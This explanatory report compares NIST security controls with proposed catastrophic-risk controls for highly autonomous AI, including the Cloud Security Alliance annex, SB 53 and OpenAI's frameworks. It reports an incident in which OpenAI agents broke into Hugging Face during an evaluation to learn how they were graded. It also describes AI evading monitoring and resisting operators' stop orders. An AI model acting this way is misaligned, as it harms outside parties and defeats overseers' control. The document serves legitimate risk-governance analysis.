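# Catastrophic-risk controls for highly autonomous AI systems, and how they differ from ordinary security controls

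## Security controls, baselines and overlays

A control is any technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation must operate or chooses to operate, such as a password rule, a locked server room or a yearly review of who may log in. Organisations that run computers already operate many ordinary security controls, which protect their information and services on the assumption that staff can detect and repair most failures. Several bodies now propose or require further controls for highly autonomous AI systems, which carry out long sequences of actions through tools (a browser, a command line, a payment interface) with little or no human approval of each step. These catastrophic-risk controls are safeguards against harm on a societal scale. It is hard to judge whether they are new, or old controls under new names, without knowing how an ordinary control set is put together.

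This section describes the method used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must use NIST's controls, except on national security systems, which have their own rules. NIST encourages everyone else to consider the controls. An agency first rates a system by the damage a security failure could do. It then takes the baseline, which is the standard set of controls for all systems with that rating, and tailors it to the system. For an unusual type of system or threat, the agency may also apply an overlay, which is a published set of additions and changes to a baseline for that type.

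### Rating a system by impact

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, sets out the rating rules. They are based on three security objectives that Congress wrote into law. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information, so a leaked patient record is a loss of confidentiality. Integrity means that the information is authentic and that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. An unnoticed change to a patient's recorded dose is a loss of integrity. Availability means timely and reliable access to the information and the system, which a hospital loses when ransomware locks it out of its records.

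For each objective the agency asks how bad a loss would be, and picks one of three impact levels.

| Impact level | Adverse effect | Effect on the organisation's work | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant, without loss of life or life-threatening injury |
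| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more primary functions stop | Severe or catastrophic, with loss of life or life-threatening injury |

The agency rates each type of information that the system holds. For each objective, the system then takes the highest rating found among those types, a rule that NIST calls the high water mark. One of the worked examples in FIPS 199 is a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data, for which confidentiality does not matter but integrity and availability are both high, and routine administrative data, which is low on all three. Taking the maximum gives low, high, high. The managers in the example then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder who learned how the system worked could do more than the first rating allowed for. NIST writes the result as

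SC (SCADA system) = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

where SC stands for security category and SCADA for supervisory control and data acquisition. The same rule then applies once more, across the three objectives, to give the whole system a single impact level. One high is enough, so the plant's control system is a high-impact system.

The word "catastrophic" has thus been part of ordinary security practice since 2004. FIPS 199 counts adverse effects on an organisation's operations, on its assets, and on individuals. Its examples of high impact include major financial loss to the organisation and an inability to perform one of its primary functions. Agencies must also consider the overall national interest when they apply the definitions. By 2020 NIST had added other organisations and the nation as a whole to the list of potential victims, but it kept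 only three impact levels. A single death is enough to reach the high level, which is the top level and has no upper limit. A dispatch system whose failure could kill one person therefore receives the same rating, and starts from the same baseline, as a system whose failure could kill a hundred thousand.

In a footnote to FIPS 199, NIST acknowledges that running programs also need protection and that an agency could rate them too. "In the interest of simplification," it assumes instead that the ratings of the information cover the worst case. That assumption is reasonable for a records database, but less so for an AI agent that stores almost nothing of value and can still spend money, send messages and run code on other machines. Raters can account for physical consequences through the integrity of sensor data, as the power-plant example shows, and a careful rater could likewise count an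 agent's access credentials as critical information. But a high rating always depends on information that someone might disclose, corrupt or block.

### From the catalogue to a baseline

NIST lists the controls in a catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53. The catalogue has 20 families, such as access control, incident response, personnel security and supply chain risk management. Each family contains base controls, many of which have numbered enhancements that make the base control stricter or more specific. NIST updates the catalogue through minor releases; the August 2025 release added three entries and revised others. NIST compares the catalogue to a toolbox and does not expect any organization to use every control.

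Least privilege, number AC-6 in the access control family, is a good control to follow through the process. It gives each user only the access that the job needs. Under the text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, an organisation allows "only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that its tasks require. An AI agent working under an employee's account is a process acting on behalf of a user, so the oldest form of the control already covers it, at least in principle.

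A separate NIST volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53B, specifies which systems need AC-6, the least-privilege control. Its tables list every control and show which baselines (low, moderate or high) include it. AC-6 is only in the moderate and high baselines. Both also include enhancements that restrict privileged accounts and require organizations to review user privileges and log the use of privileged functions. The high baseline adds a restriction on privileged commands issued over a network.

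Many entries in the catalogue are not in any baseline. One of them is AC-3(2), dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action. An agency that runs a high-impact system and implements its entire baseline will therefore not have a two-person rule for dangerous commands unless it adds one.

NIST states that the baselines assume networked, general-purpose systems with many users, holding information that stays useful for days or weeks, in organisations with the staff and money to operate the controls. None of the baselines, including the one for high-impact systems, addresses insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time). NIST describes a baseline as only a starting point and says that an organisation facing either threat will probably need more controls from the catalogue. The omission is important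 for AI because a developer of a dangerous model would worry about corrupt employees and state intelligence services in particular.

### Tailoring

Few organisations use a NIST baseline unchanged. Tailoring starts with scoping, where the organisation drops controls for technology it doesn't have. Scoping can also remove some requirements that apply only because of the high water mark. If a system is moderate-impact only because of confidentiality, the organisation may drop an enhancement that serves availability alone. Where a baseline control is impractical, the organisation may choose a compensating control that gives comparable protection. For example, an office too small to divide duties might audit more often instead.

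Other tailoring makes a control more specific or stricter. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for the organisation to fill. In *AC-6 Least Privilege*, another public copy of the control, the enhancement on security functions has a blank for the individuals the organisation will authorise, and the enhancement on reviewing privileges lets the organisation set the terms of the review. An auditor has little to check until someone fills the blanks. Sometimes a higher authority fills them for everybody. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, fills one such blank with "all security functions" in its *Access Control*, so the cloud provider cannot choose the value.

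An organisation can also add controls that no baseline selects. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) added to its access standard two least-privilege enhancements that are not in any NIST baseline, one on privileged access by outsiders and one on the privileges with which code runs. The standard also allows parameter values from an outside overlay for high-value assets.

When tailoring a baseline, an organisation may not remove a control that law or federal policy requires. It must account for every control in the baseline and have the responsible officials approve the resulting plan. It must also record its reasons for each control it removes, which an auditor later reads.

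### From a control to an audit finding

In the assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors check whether the organisation has implemented a control correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome. The detailed procedures are in a companion to the catalogue, Pillitteri's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022). *800-53a*, a set of notes on that companion volume, explains that assessors examine documents and mechanisms, interview people and run tests.

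Suppose an agency runs a moderate-impact system that pays out grants, and its security plan requires a review of privileges every quarter. The assessor reads the plan, asks for the review records, and finds that the last two are missing. An administrator explains in an interview that the team was busy with a migration. The assessor then logs in as an automated reporting process that should only read payment data and tries to change an amount. The change goes through because someone gave the process administrator rights during the migration and never removed them. The assessor reports that AC-6 is not satisfied because the process has write access to payment records without a documented need, and no quarterly review has been performed since January. The agency removes the rights the same day and enters the overdue reviews in its plan of action and milestones, a dated list of weaknesses it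 still has to correct.

NIST cautions against reading too much into a pass or fail on one control, since protection usually comes from several controls that reinforce each other. If a second official has to release every payment, the excess rights may have done no harm. If the process could also erase its own logs, the agency doesn't know what happened in those months and has a much bigger problem. In both cases, the routine works because the agency has time to act on the finding before damage occurs, or can recover the money afterwards.

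### Overlays

Tailoring by each organisation separately is slow, and two organisations with the same problem may choose different controls. An overlay is tailored once for a whole class of systems. NIST recommends one when the systems differ from the assumptions behind the baselines, or when a particular technology or threat needs specific controls. The standard example covers industrial control systems, where computers run physical machinery. NIST also lists insider threats and advanced persistent threats as suitable subjects, and overlays for them are one way to fill the gap that the baselines leave. NIST has chosen the overlay format for its own work on AI systems.

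An overlay may add, change or remove controls, and it may set values, accepted by the whole group, for the parameters that controls leave open. It can be derived from a baseline or written independently. Under NIST's suggested outline, an overlay should identify its version and the events that would trigger an update, describe the intended environment and threats, and justify each control selected or left out. It should also give criteria, perhaps a short decision tree, for deciding whether it applies to a given system. NIST warns that widely divergent overlays on one topic may be counterproductive, which is relevant now that several bodies are writing rules for the same AI systems.

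### The AI Controls Matrix and the Catastrophic Risk Annex

The most explicit attempt to write such an addition for catastrophic AI risk comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that publishes security guidance and runs an assurance programme for cloud services. It builds on the Alliance's own control set, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. It comes with a 320-item questionnaire for assessing oneself or a supplier, guidelines for auditors, and mappings to other frameworks, including the EU AI Act. A new Model Security domain has 13 controls on model integrity, running models for users, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run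 or alter the model.

An organisation using NIST's catalogue starts with the impact level, while one using the matrix picks controls according to its systems and its role. It may develop models, host them in a cloud, build applications on them, orchestrate services, or simply be a customer. This suits an industry in which one company trains a model, a second hosts it and a third gives it tools, because each could otherwise assume that another was handling security.

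The Alliance announced the Catastrophic Risk Annex on 29 April 2026, through a non-profit foundation it had launched for AI security. The announcement, *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), defines catastrophic risks by their potential for "large-scale, irreversible, and society-wide consequences", and gives loss of human oversight as an example. This is a far higher bar than the high impact level in FIPS 199, but it includes no threshold in deaths or money, so readers could disagree about borderline cases. The annex is meant to identify the controls in the matrix that are most relevant to these risks, add new ones where there are gaps, and state what evidence and tests an independent assessor would need. In NIST's terms, it would be an overlay on the matrix.

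The Alliance justifies the project by arguing that traditional frameworks don't consider systems that act autonomously, and that many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture behaviour at run time, and too narrow for failures that spread. The first criticism of the controls is only partly fair to NIST, whose controls become testable once an organisation fills in the values they leave open. The criticism that controls are static seems stronger, because a quarterly review of privileges, though sensible for staff accounts, is a weak check on a process that can take thousands of actions between reviews.

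The April schedule has four phases. The controls were to be written from June to September 2026, in families such as autonomy limits, tool governance and containment (technical limits on what an AI system can reach). Protocols for testing them follow from October to December 2026, then pilot assessments with AI laboratories, businesses and cloud providers in the first half of 2027. In the second half of 2027, the Alliance plans public registry entries and a report on the state of such controls. The project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, gives a completion target of December 2027 and names the funder Coefficient Giving as founding benefactor. According to the page, an expert group from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is already at work.

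Neither page contains any controls. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) presented the project again in a press release, now in three phases, but it again included no control text and still wrote that the expert group "will convene". Compared with NIST's outline for an overlay, these documents provide a purpose, a timetable and the names of some control families, but no criteria for deciding which systems the annex covers and no justification for any particular control.

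The Alliance's Labs site has a more concrete text, a draft annex dated 27 March 2026. It describes individual controls, including limits on autonomous action and mechanisms for stopping a system, in enough detail to compare them with their conventional counterparts. The draft predates the public announcement by a month and the start of the project by more than two months, so it can't be the work of the expert group as the schedule describes it. The announcement, the project page and the August press release do not mention it. Other papers on the Labs site carry a notice that they are AI-assisted and unreviewed. It is unclear whether this is also true of the annex, so it is safest to treat it the same way.

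The draft is therefore good evidence only of what a catastrophic-risk control might look like. Readers can judge a proposed control on its merits, regardless of who or what wrote it, but the draft's factual claims need an outside source. Two incidents it reports, a four-billion-dollar trading error in June 2025 and a European grid failure in July 2023, should not count as real events unless independent reporting confirms them.

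## Which AI systems the extra controls apply to

Catastrophic-risk controls apply to AI systems that are highly autonomous and could also cause catastrophic harm. A system can easily have one of these properties without the other.

### Dangerous systems and autonomous systems

Many highly autonomous systems could not cause a catastrophe. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, in which 65% of organisations reported at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the previous year. The most common consequence was data exposure (61%), followed by operational disruption (43%), and 35% reported financial losses. These percentages are self-reported and therefore rough, but ordinary incident-response teams know how to handle losses of these kinds.

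The reverse case is a chatbot with no tools that helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen. The chatbot takes no actions, and a person does the laboratory work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps routes from AI hazards to harm and classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as human misuse, not as something an AI system does alone.

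An emergency stop for agents would do little about the chatbot, because the harm comes from an answer it has already given. Its developer needs to make it refuse such requests and perhaps vet its users. Limits on actions and mechanisms for halting a system make most sense for systems with both properties.

### Autonomy and loss of control

People use "autonomy" to mean either what a model is able to do alone or what its operator lets it do alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, uses the first meaning. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. An operator can still require human approval for every step such a model takes, or give a mediocre model free use of a payment system. The second meaning is more useful for choosing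 controls because the operator can quickly change what a model is allowed to do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, does not specify a level of autonomy. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, one kind of catastrophic risk involves conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The act does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether an employee who approves two hundred actions an hour without reading them would be providing meaningful oversight.

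Definitions of loss of control vary more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, applies the term to an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and to autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, because an agent could steal money and still stop when told to. OpenAI grades models in three tiers, ranging from models that complete multi-step tasks and deceive only when heavily prompted to models that outperform the best human experts and can evade monitoring. It calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

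Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) starts from scenarios. The researchers, who study deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it starts). This gave them three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
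- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

If an agent deletes a company's database against orders, that is a deviation, and ordinary backups may be an adequate response. Catastrophic-risk controls are for the other two categories. The boundaries between Apollo's categories are approximate, so an organisation still needs a numerical threshold to decide whether a particular system is in scope.

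### How much harm counts as catastrophic

The available numbers are far apart.

| Document | Threshold | What the threshold applies to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A single incident involving one of three kinds of model conduct |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Severe harm generally, with no single-incident rule |
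| Draft annex | 100,000 people affected | Failure of infrastructure |

The unofficial draft annex of March 2026 sorts catastrophic risks into four categories. It also reports OpenAI's threshold but understates it. The figures in the table come from a footnote in OpenAI's own document, which counts grave injury as well as death. These figures may change because OpenAI is revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

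If somebody used a model's expert-level advice to make a chemical weapon that killed 300 people, the death toll would be six times SB 53's figure of 50 but well short of OpenAI's "thousands". The financial thresholds are further apart, since OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars is at least two hundred times California's $1 billion. OpenAI uses both sets of thresholds. It adopts 50 fatalities or $1 billion in its Frontier Governance Framework, and says there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's reason for the higher bar in the Preparedness Framework is that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

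The bill's threshold of 50 people does not come from a theory of catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the threshold as 100 people, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives it as 50. Chin, by contrast, uses "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm.

The draft annex instead counts people "affected". If that includes people who only lose power, a six-hour blackout across a city of 150,000 would meet the draft's threshold even if it injured no one. Such a blackout would almost certainly fall outside the other two definitions.

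Under SB 53, harm above the threshold counts only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. A mistake by an agent that is following instructions, regardless of the death toll, does not obviously fit any of these.

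### Triggers based on training compute

Rule-writers can't easily know in advance whether a system could kill 50 people, so they base the controls on a trigger, a fact that is easier to observe. SB 53 uses the amount of computation that went into training. It covers a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) if training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. For example, a model is covered if its developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

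This kind of trigger has two advantages that a capability finding lacks. A developer can usually tell before training whether it will cross the threshold, and an outsider has some chance of checking. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, California's Department of Technology reviews the definition each year and recommends whether to update it.

Training compute is only a proxy for danger. California's legislature concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The compute count also stops when training ends, so it doesn't change if a company later gives the model better tools, lets it work for longer, or connects it to a chemical plant.

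### Triggers based on measured capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by their capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to open unprecedented ones. For cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

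To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with warning scores set in advance. Staff report the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert testing. To approximate what a determined attacker would get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools. It still treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more from the same model.

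A capability finding is a judgement made under uncertainty, and it can change quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* said that OpenAI now believed Astra met the threshold, making it the company's first model with that designation. It described the ability as one the model has "with the right tools and access", so a finding of this kind already includes an assumption about deployment.

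The larger gap is in what developers choose to measure. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria, one of which is that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021. It puts long-range autonomy on a separate list for further research. Capability tests are also a poor guide to harm from incompetence. Chin separates cases where a model succeeds at something people don't want from cases where it fails at something they do want. Being bad at running a water plant would make a model more dangerous there, but would not make it cross any dangerous-capability threshold.

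### Triggers based on tools and authority

Apollo Research argues that capability measurement is too immature to support systematic governance, and proposes assessing the model's deployment context, tools and permissions instead. An organisation first asks whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It then lists the model's affordances (the actions its tools make possible) and removes those the task does not need. Finally, it cuts permissions to the minimum, following the least-privilege rule from ordinary security.

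An organisation can do all this today without settling how intelligent the model is, but it has to know that the agent exists, because an unlisted agent will not go through a deployment review. In the survey described in Infosecurity Magazine, 68% of respondents said they were highly confident in their view of the agents on their network, while 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

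A deployment trigger also comes too late for some dangers, because someone can steal a model before any customer has connected it to anything. And a list of permissions reflects what a system can do only as long as the technical limits hold. After a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone to contain highly capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI now asks at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and its access. Considering both seems right, because a strong model can turn a small permission into a larger one.

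### The draft annex's expert panel

The draft annex's qualification test relies on expert opinion. At least seven experts score the probability and magnitude of the harm in three rounds. The case qualifies if the median score reaches "Possible" for probability and "Severe" for magnitude. Expert surveys often use repeated rounds so that people can revise their scores after seeing what the others thought.

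The median is the middle score when all the scores stand in order, so with seven experts it is the fourth. Suppose that three vote "Unlikely" and four vote "Possible", one step higher:

Unlikely, Unlikely, Unlikely, **Possible**, Possible, Possible, Possible

The fourth vote is "Possible", and the case qualifies if the magnitude score is also high enough. Now one expert moves from "Possible" to "Unlikely":

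Unlikely, Unlikely, Unlikely, **Unlikely**, Possible, Possible, Possible

The case no longer qualifies. Any rule with a cut-off has close cases, but a panel of seven produces many of them. If 60% of all suitable experts would vote "Possible" and 40% "Unlikely", seven experts picked at random and voting independently would have a median of "Possible" about 71% of the time. Two such panels assessing the same system would therefore disagree about 41% of the time. With 21 experts, the median would be "Possible" about 83% of the time. Discussion between rounds might bring the experts closer together, but they could also converge on a mistake.

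A more serious problem is that the test treats probability and magnitude as separate requirements. If four of seven experts think an outcome unlikely, the test is not met, even if all seven agree that the outcome would kill a million people. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the official annex as addressing the "highest-impact, lowest-probability risks" of advanced AI. A panel that follows the draft's rule could exclude many of those risks. Lowering the required probability as the magnitude rises would fix this, but it would make the rule more complicated.

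### A grid agent on a bought-in model

Suppose a utility that supplies electricity to 400,000 people has built an AI agent that adjusts generator output and switches lines as demand changes, without a human approving each step. The agent runs on a model that the utility buys from a developer. The agent seems to have both properties, but whether the extra controls apply depends on which of the three kinds of trigger is used.

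Whether SB 53 applies depends first on how much compute the developer used to train the model. If the developer used 6 × 10^25 operations, the act does not apply to it. If it used 2 × 10^26, the act applies, and the developer has duties of disclosure and incident reporting. On the plain reading, the utility has no such duties in either case, because a "frontier developer" is whoever trained the model. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes the act as unusual because it regulates the makers of AI models instead of the businesses that deploy them.

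Even with the larger model, the act might not cover the most likely accident. Suppose the agent misreads a faulty sensor in January and switches off the wrong line, and 60 people die in the cold. That is more than 50 deaths, but the agent did not commit a cyberattack or a listed crime, or evade anyone's control. If it had kept switching lines after the operators ordered it to stop, the case would look much more like evasion of a user's control.

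The capability test also exempts the agent if the model is below High in all three of OpenAI's tracked areas, none of which covers the safe operation of a power grid. A model that reached High for cybersecurity would need safeguards, but mainly against people who want to use it for attacks. The harm is also small by OpenAI's standard. To cause even $200 billion in damage, the blackout would have to cost $500,000 per person served by the utility. Two thousand deaths or grave injuries would be one for every 200 people served, which is conceivable in a very long winter blackout but not in most others.

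A deployment test that uses the draft annex's figure gives the opposite result. The utility serves four times the threshold, so the agent meets the test if it could cut off a quarter of the utility's customers. Whether it could depends on its permissions. If it may only recommend changes for an engineer to make, it is no longer highly autonomous. If it may switch lines but automatic relays would isolate a fault, three of the seven experts might vote "Unlikely" because of the relays, and one vote would then decide the outcome.

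The utility could also stay under the threshold by running five agents, each responsible for 80,000 people. If all five use the same model, they may all misread a situation in the same way at once, so a sensible test would count them together.

| Test | Result for the grid agent | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Nobody |
| Compute, model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Model covered | The developer |
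| Capability, model below High in every tracked area | No extra safeguards | Nobody, until the model crosses a threshold |
| Deployment, agent able to cut off 100,000 people | Covered, if the panel agrees | The utility |

The deployment test gives the most sensible answer because it puts the duty on the utility, which can take away the agent's permissions. But the draft annex isn't binding, so the utility would have this duty only if it adopted the test or a regulator or customer required it to. The utility also knows its relays far better than it knows the model. The developer knows the model better, but may never learn that a customer has connected it to a grid. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the utility's assessment will be out of date. The utility would therefore need a contract that gives it the developer's test results and a warning before every update.

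## How catastrophic harm changes what a control must do

The utility in the last example already limits its grid agent's privileges, keeps logs and has a plan for restoring power. The argument for adding more controls, even if those work, has three premises: the harm may be irreversible, it falls mostly on people outside the organisation, and there is no record of past losses from which to estimate how often it will happen. Each premise contradicts an assumption behind ordinary security practice.

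| Premise | Assumption it removes | What the control must do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The harm may be irreversible | The organisation can recover | Act before the harm, without depending on a single safeguard |
| Outsiders bear most of the harm | The system's owner may accept the risk | Meet a level of risk that somebody other than the owner sets |
| There is no loss record | Experience shows whether the controls are strong enough | Rest on an analysis of how the harm could arise, with a margin for error |

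### Irreversible harm

Risk analysts sometimes draw a risk as a bow tie. The unwanted event is the knot. Its causes and the controls that block them are on the left, and its consequences and the controls that limit them are on the right. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend the diagram to AI developers because it is simple and focuses on controls. An office network has many controls on the right side, such as backups, spare equipment, replacement passwords, and insurance.

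The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how well the right side can work. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff revoked and replaced the affected credentials, tightened the rules on what may run on their clusters, and improved alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. These conventional measures help because a stolen credential is useless once its owner has replaced it. Nobody can revoke an engineered pathogen in the same way, though hospitals and vaccines can reduce the number of deaths.

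Learning from accidents is not an acceptable way to improve controls if the first accident is large enough to overwhelm a country. After a plane crash, by contrast, investigators can find the cause and manufacturers can change the design before the next one, so the industry recovers even though the deaths are permanent. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't distinguish catastrophic harm from ordinary harm, and the high impact level in FIPS 199 already covers loss of life.

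Timing matters much more when the harm could be catastrophic. An alert that reaches an engineer in five minutes can help stop a data theft that takes an hour, but it comes too late to stop an agent that can black out a city in two seconds. Repairs also become more urgent. An agency can leave an overdue privilege review on its list of weaknesses for a few months, but a utility that discovers its emergency stop doesn't work should suspend the agent until the stop is fixed.

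Designers can also make some of the harm reversible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor borrow an idea from human-computer interaction and propose designing systems so that people can undo any action that changes something. The grid agent could, for example, publish each switching plan ten minutes before it takes effect, so an engineer could cancel it. This would work for planned maintenance but not for a fault that needs a response within a second.

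Engineers use several layers of protection against harm that remains irreversible. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) illustrates why with a January 1961 accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which a B-52 bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, and the aircraft's break-up made two more ineffective. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

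Suppose that each of four safeguards fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one time in 10,000.

If four safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. If the same accident always disables three of them, only the fourth is left, and the chance is one in ten, a thousand times higher. So a system needs several safeguards that don't share a cause of failure. An organisation could implement a whole NIST baseline and still manage most of its controls through one administrator account, so a single stolen password would defeat them together.

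### Harm to people outside the organisation

Some risk always remains after an organisation has applied its controls, and in ordinary practice a senior official accepts it for the organisation. This is reasonable if the organisation also bears the loss. The Cloud Security Alliance compares an organisation that gives agents credentials, tools and network access to the operator of a small chemical plant, because the agents' mistakes can affect suppliers, partners and strangers "who never agreed to your risk decisions". Hugging Face was one of these outside parties in July, when an OpenAI evaluation went wrong.

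A simple calculation shows how far the owner's view of a risk can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is the probability times the damage:

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year.

The firm that runs the agent can lose at most $1 billion, because that is all it has. Its own expected loss is therefore

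0.0001 × $1 billion = $100,000 a year.

Suppose the agent earns the firm $4 million a year and is worth $5 million a year to its customers beyond what they pay. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve the chance of disaster.

| Option | Net yearly value to the firm | Net yearly value to everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run the agent | 0 | 0 |
| Run it without the safeguard | 4 − 0.1 = $3.9 million | 4 + 5 − 10 = −$1 million |
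| Run it with the safeguard | 4 − 2 − 0.05 = $1.95 million | 4 + 5 − 2 − 5 = $2 million |

The safeguard would benefit society as a whole but leave the firm worse off. Its managers can follow ordinary risk acceptance correctly and still underspend, because their accounts exclude 99% of the expected loss. Even a perfect safeguard would be worth only $100,000 a year to the firm. The problem is worse at smaller firms, which have less to lose but may be running an equally dangerous agent.

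Legal liability closes only part of this gap, since a court can't collect $100 billion from a firm that has $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less to firms with good safeguards, but *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a later essay on Kapoor and Narayanan's site, points out that markets are bad at pricing rare, extreme losses. It cites the insurance market Lloyd's, which has warned that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb and which does not cover severe state-backed attacks.

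The remaining option is for someone other than the owner to decide how much risk is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose drastic measures against AI, agree that regulators often need to do this. They list American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety, which harmed workers or customers, until regulation made the companies bear the cost. A control for external harm must therefore require the firm to reach a set level of safety, but can let it choose how.

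### No record of past losses

A bank can count fraudulent card payments each month, add a control, and see whether the number falls. Operators of AI agents are quickly gaining similar experience with small failures, but nobody has a comparable record of AI accidents that cost $100 billion.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, there are two sound ways to estimate a probability. One uses a set of similar past events, as car insurers do. The other uses a precise model of the process, as a poker player can. They argue that neither is available for AI catastrophes, so published estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

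This matters for the worked example, where the risk of 1 in 10,000 was an assumption. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, halving it saves only $500,000 a year, and the $2 million safeguard costs more than it saves. If it is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard saves $50 million a year. A firm that runs the agent for five years without a disaster learns almost nothing about which figure is right, because that outcome is likely under all three.

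Without a record of past losses, the case for a control has to rest on an analysis of how the harm could happen. Koessler and Schuett reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and kept those that can deal with harm to society and with rare, severe events. They left out methods for making people reliable at routine tasks and for assessing the reliability of hardware. They kept the Delphi technique, a structured way to collect expert forecasts, and the draft annex's entry panel resembles it.

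Another is system-theoretic process analysis. The analyst starts with an outcome to avoid and works backwards to find how the controls could fail to prevent it. For the grid agent, the outcome might be a hospital district without power in January. Perhaps an engineer presses the stop button, but the stop command waits in a queue behind two hundred commands from the agent, or a relay isolates a fault as designed, but the agent treats the isolated line as an error and reconnects it. No component is broken in either case, so inspecting the parts individually would not reveal the problem.

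Koessler and Schuett warn that these methods are not enough for catastrophic AI risk, and that developers also need to test models for dangerous capabilities. Such an analysis can only include failures that somebody thought of.

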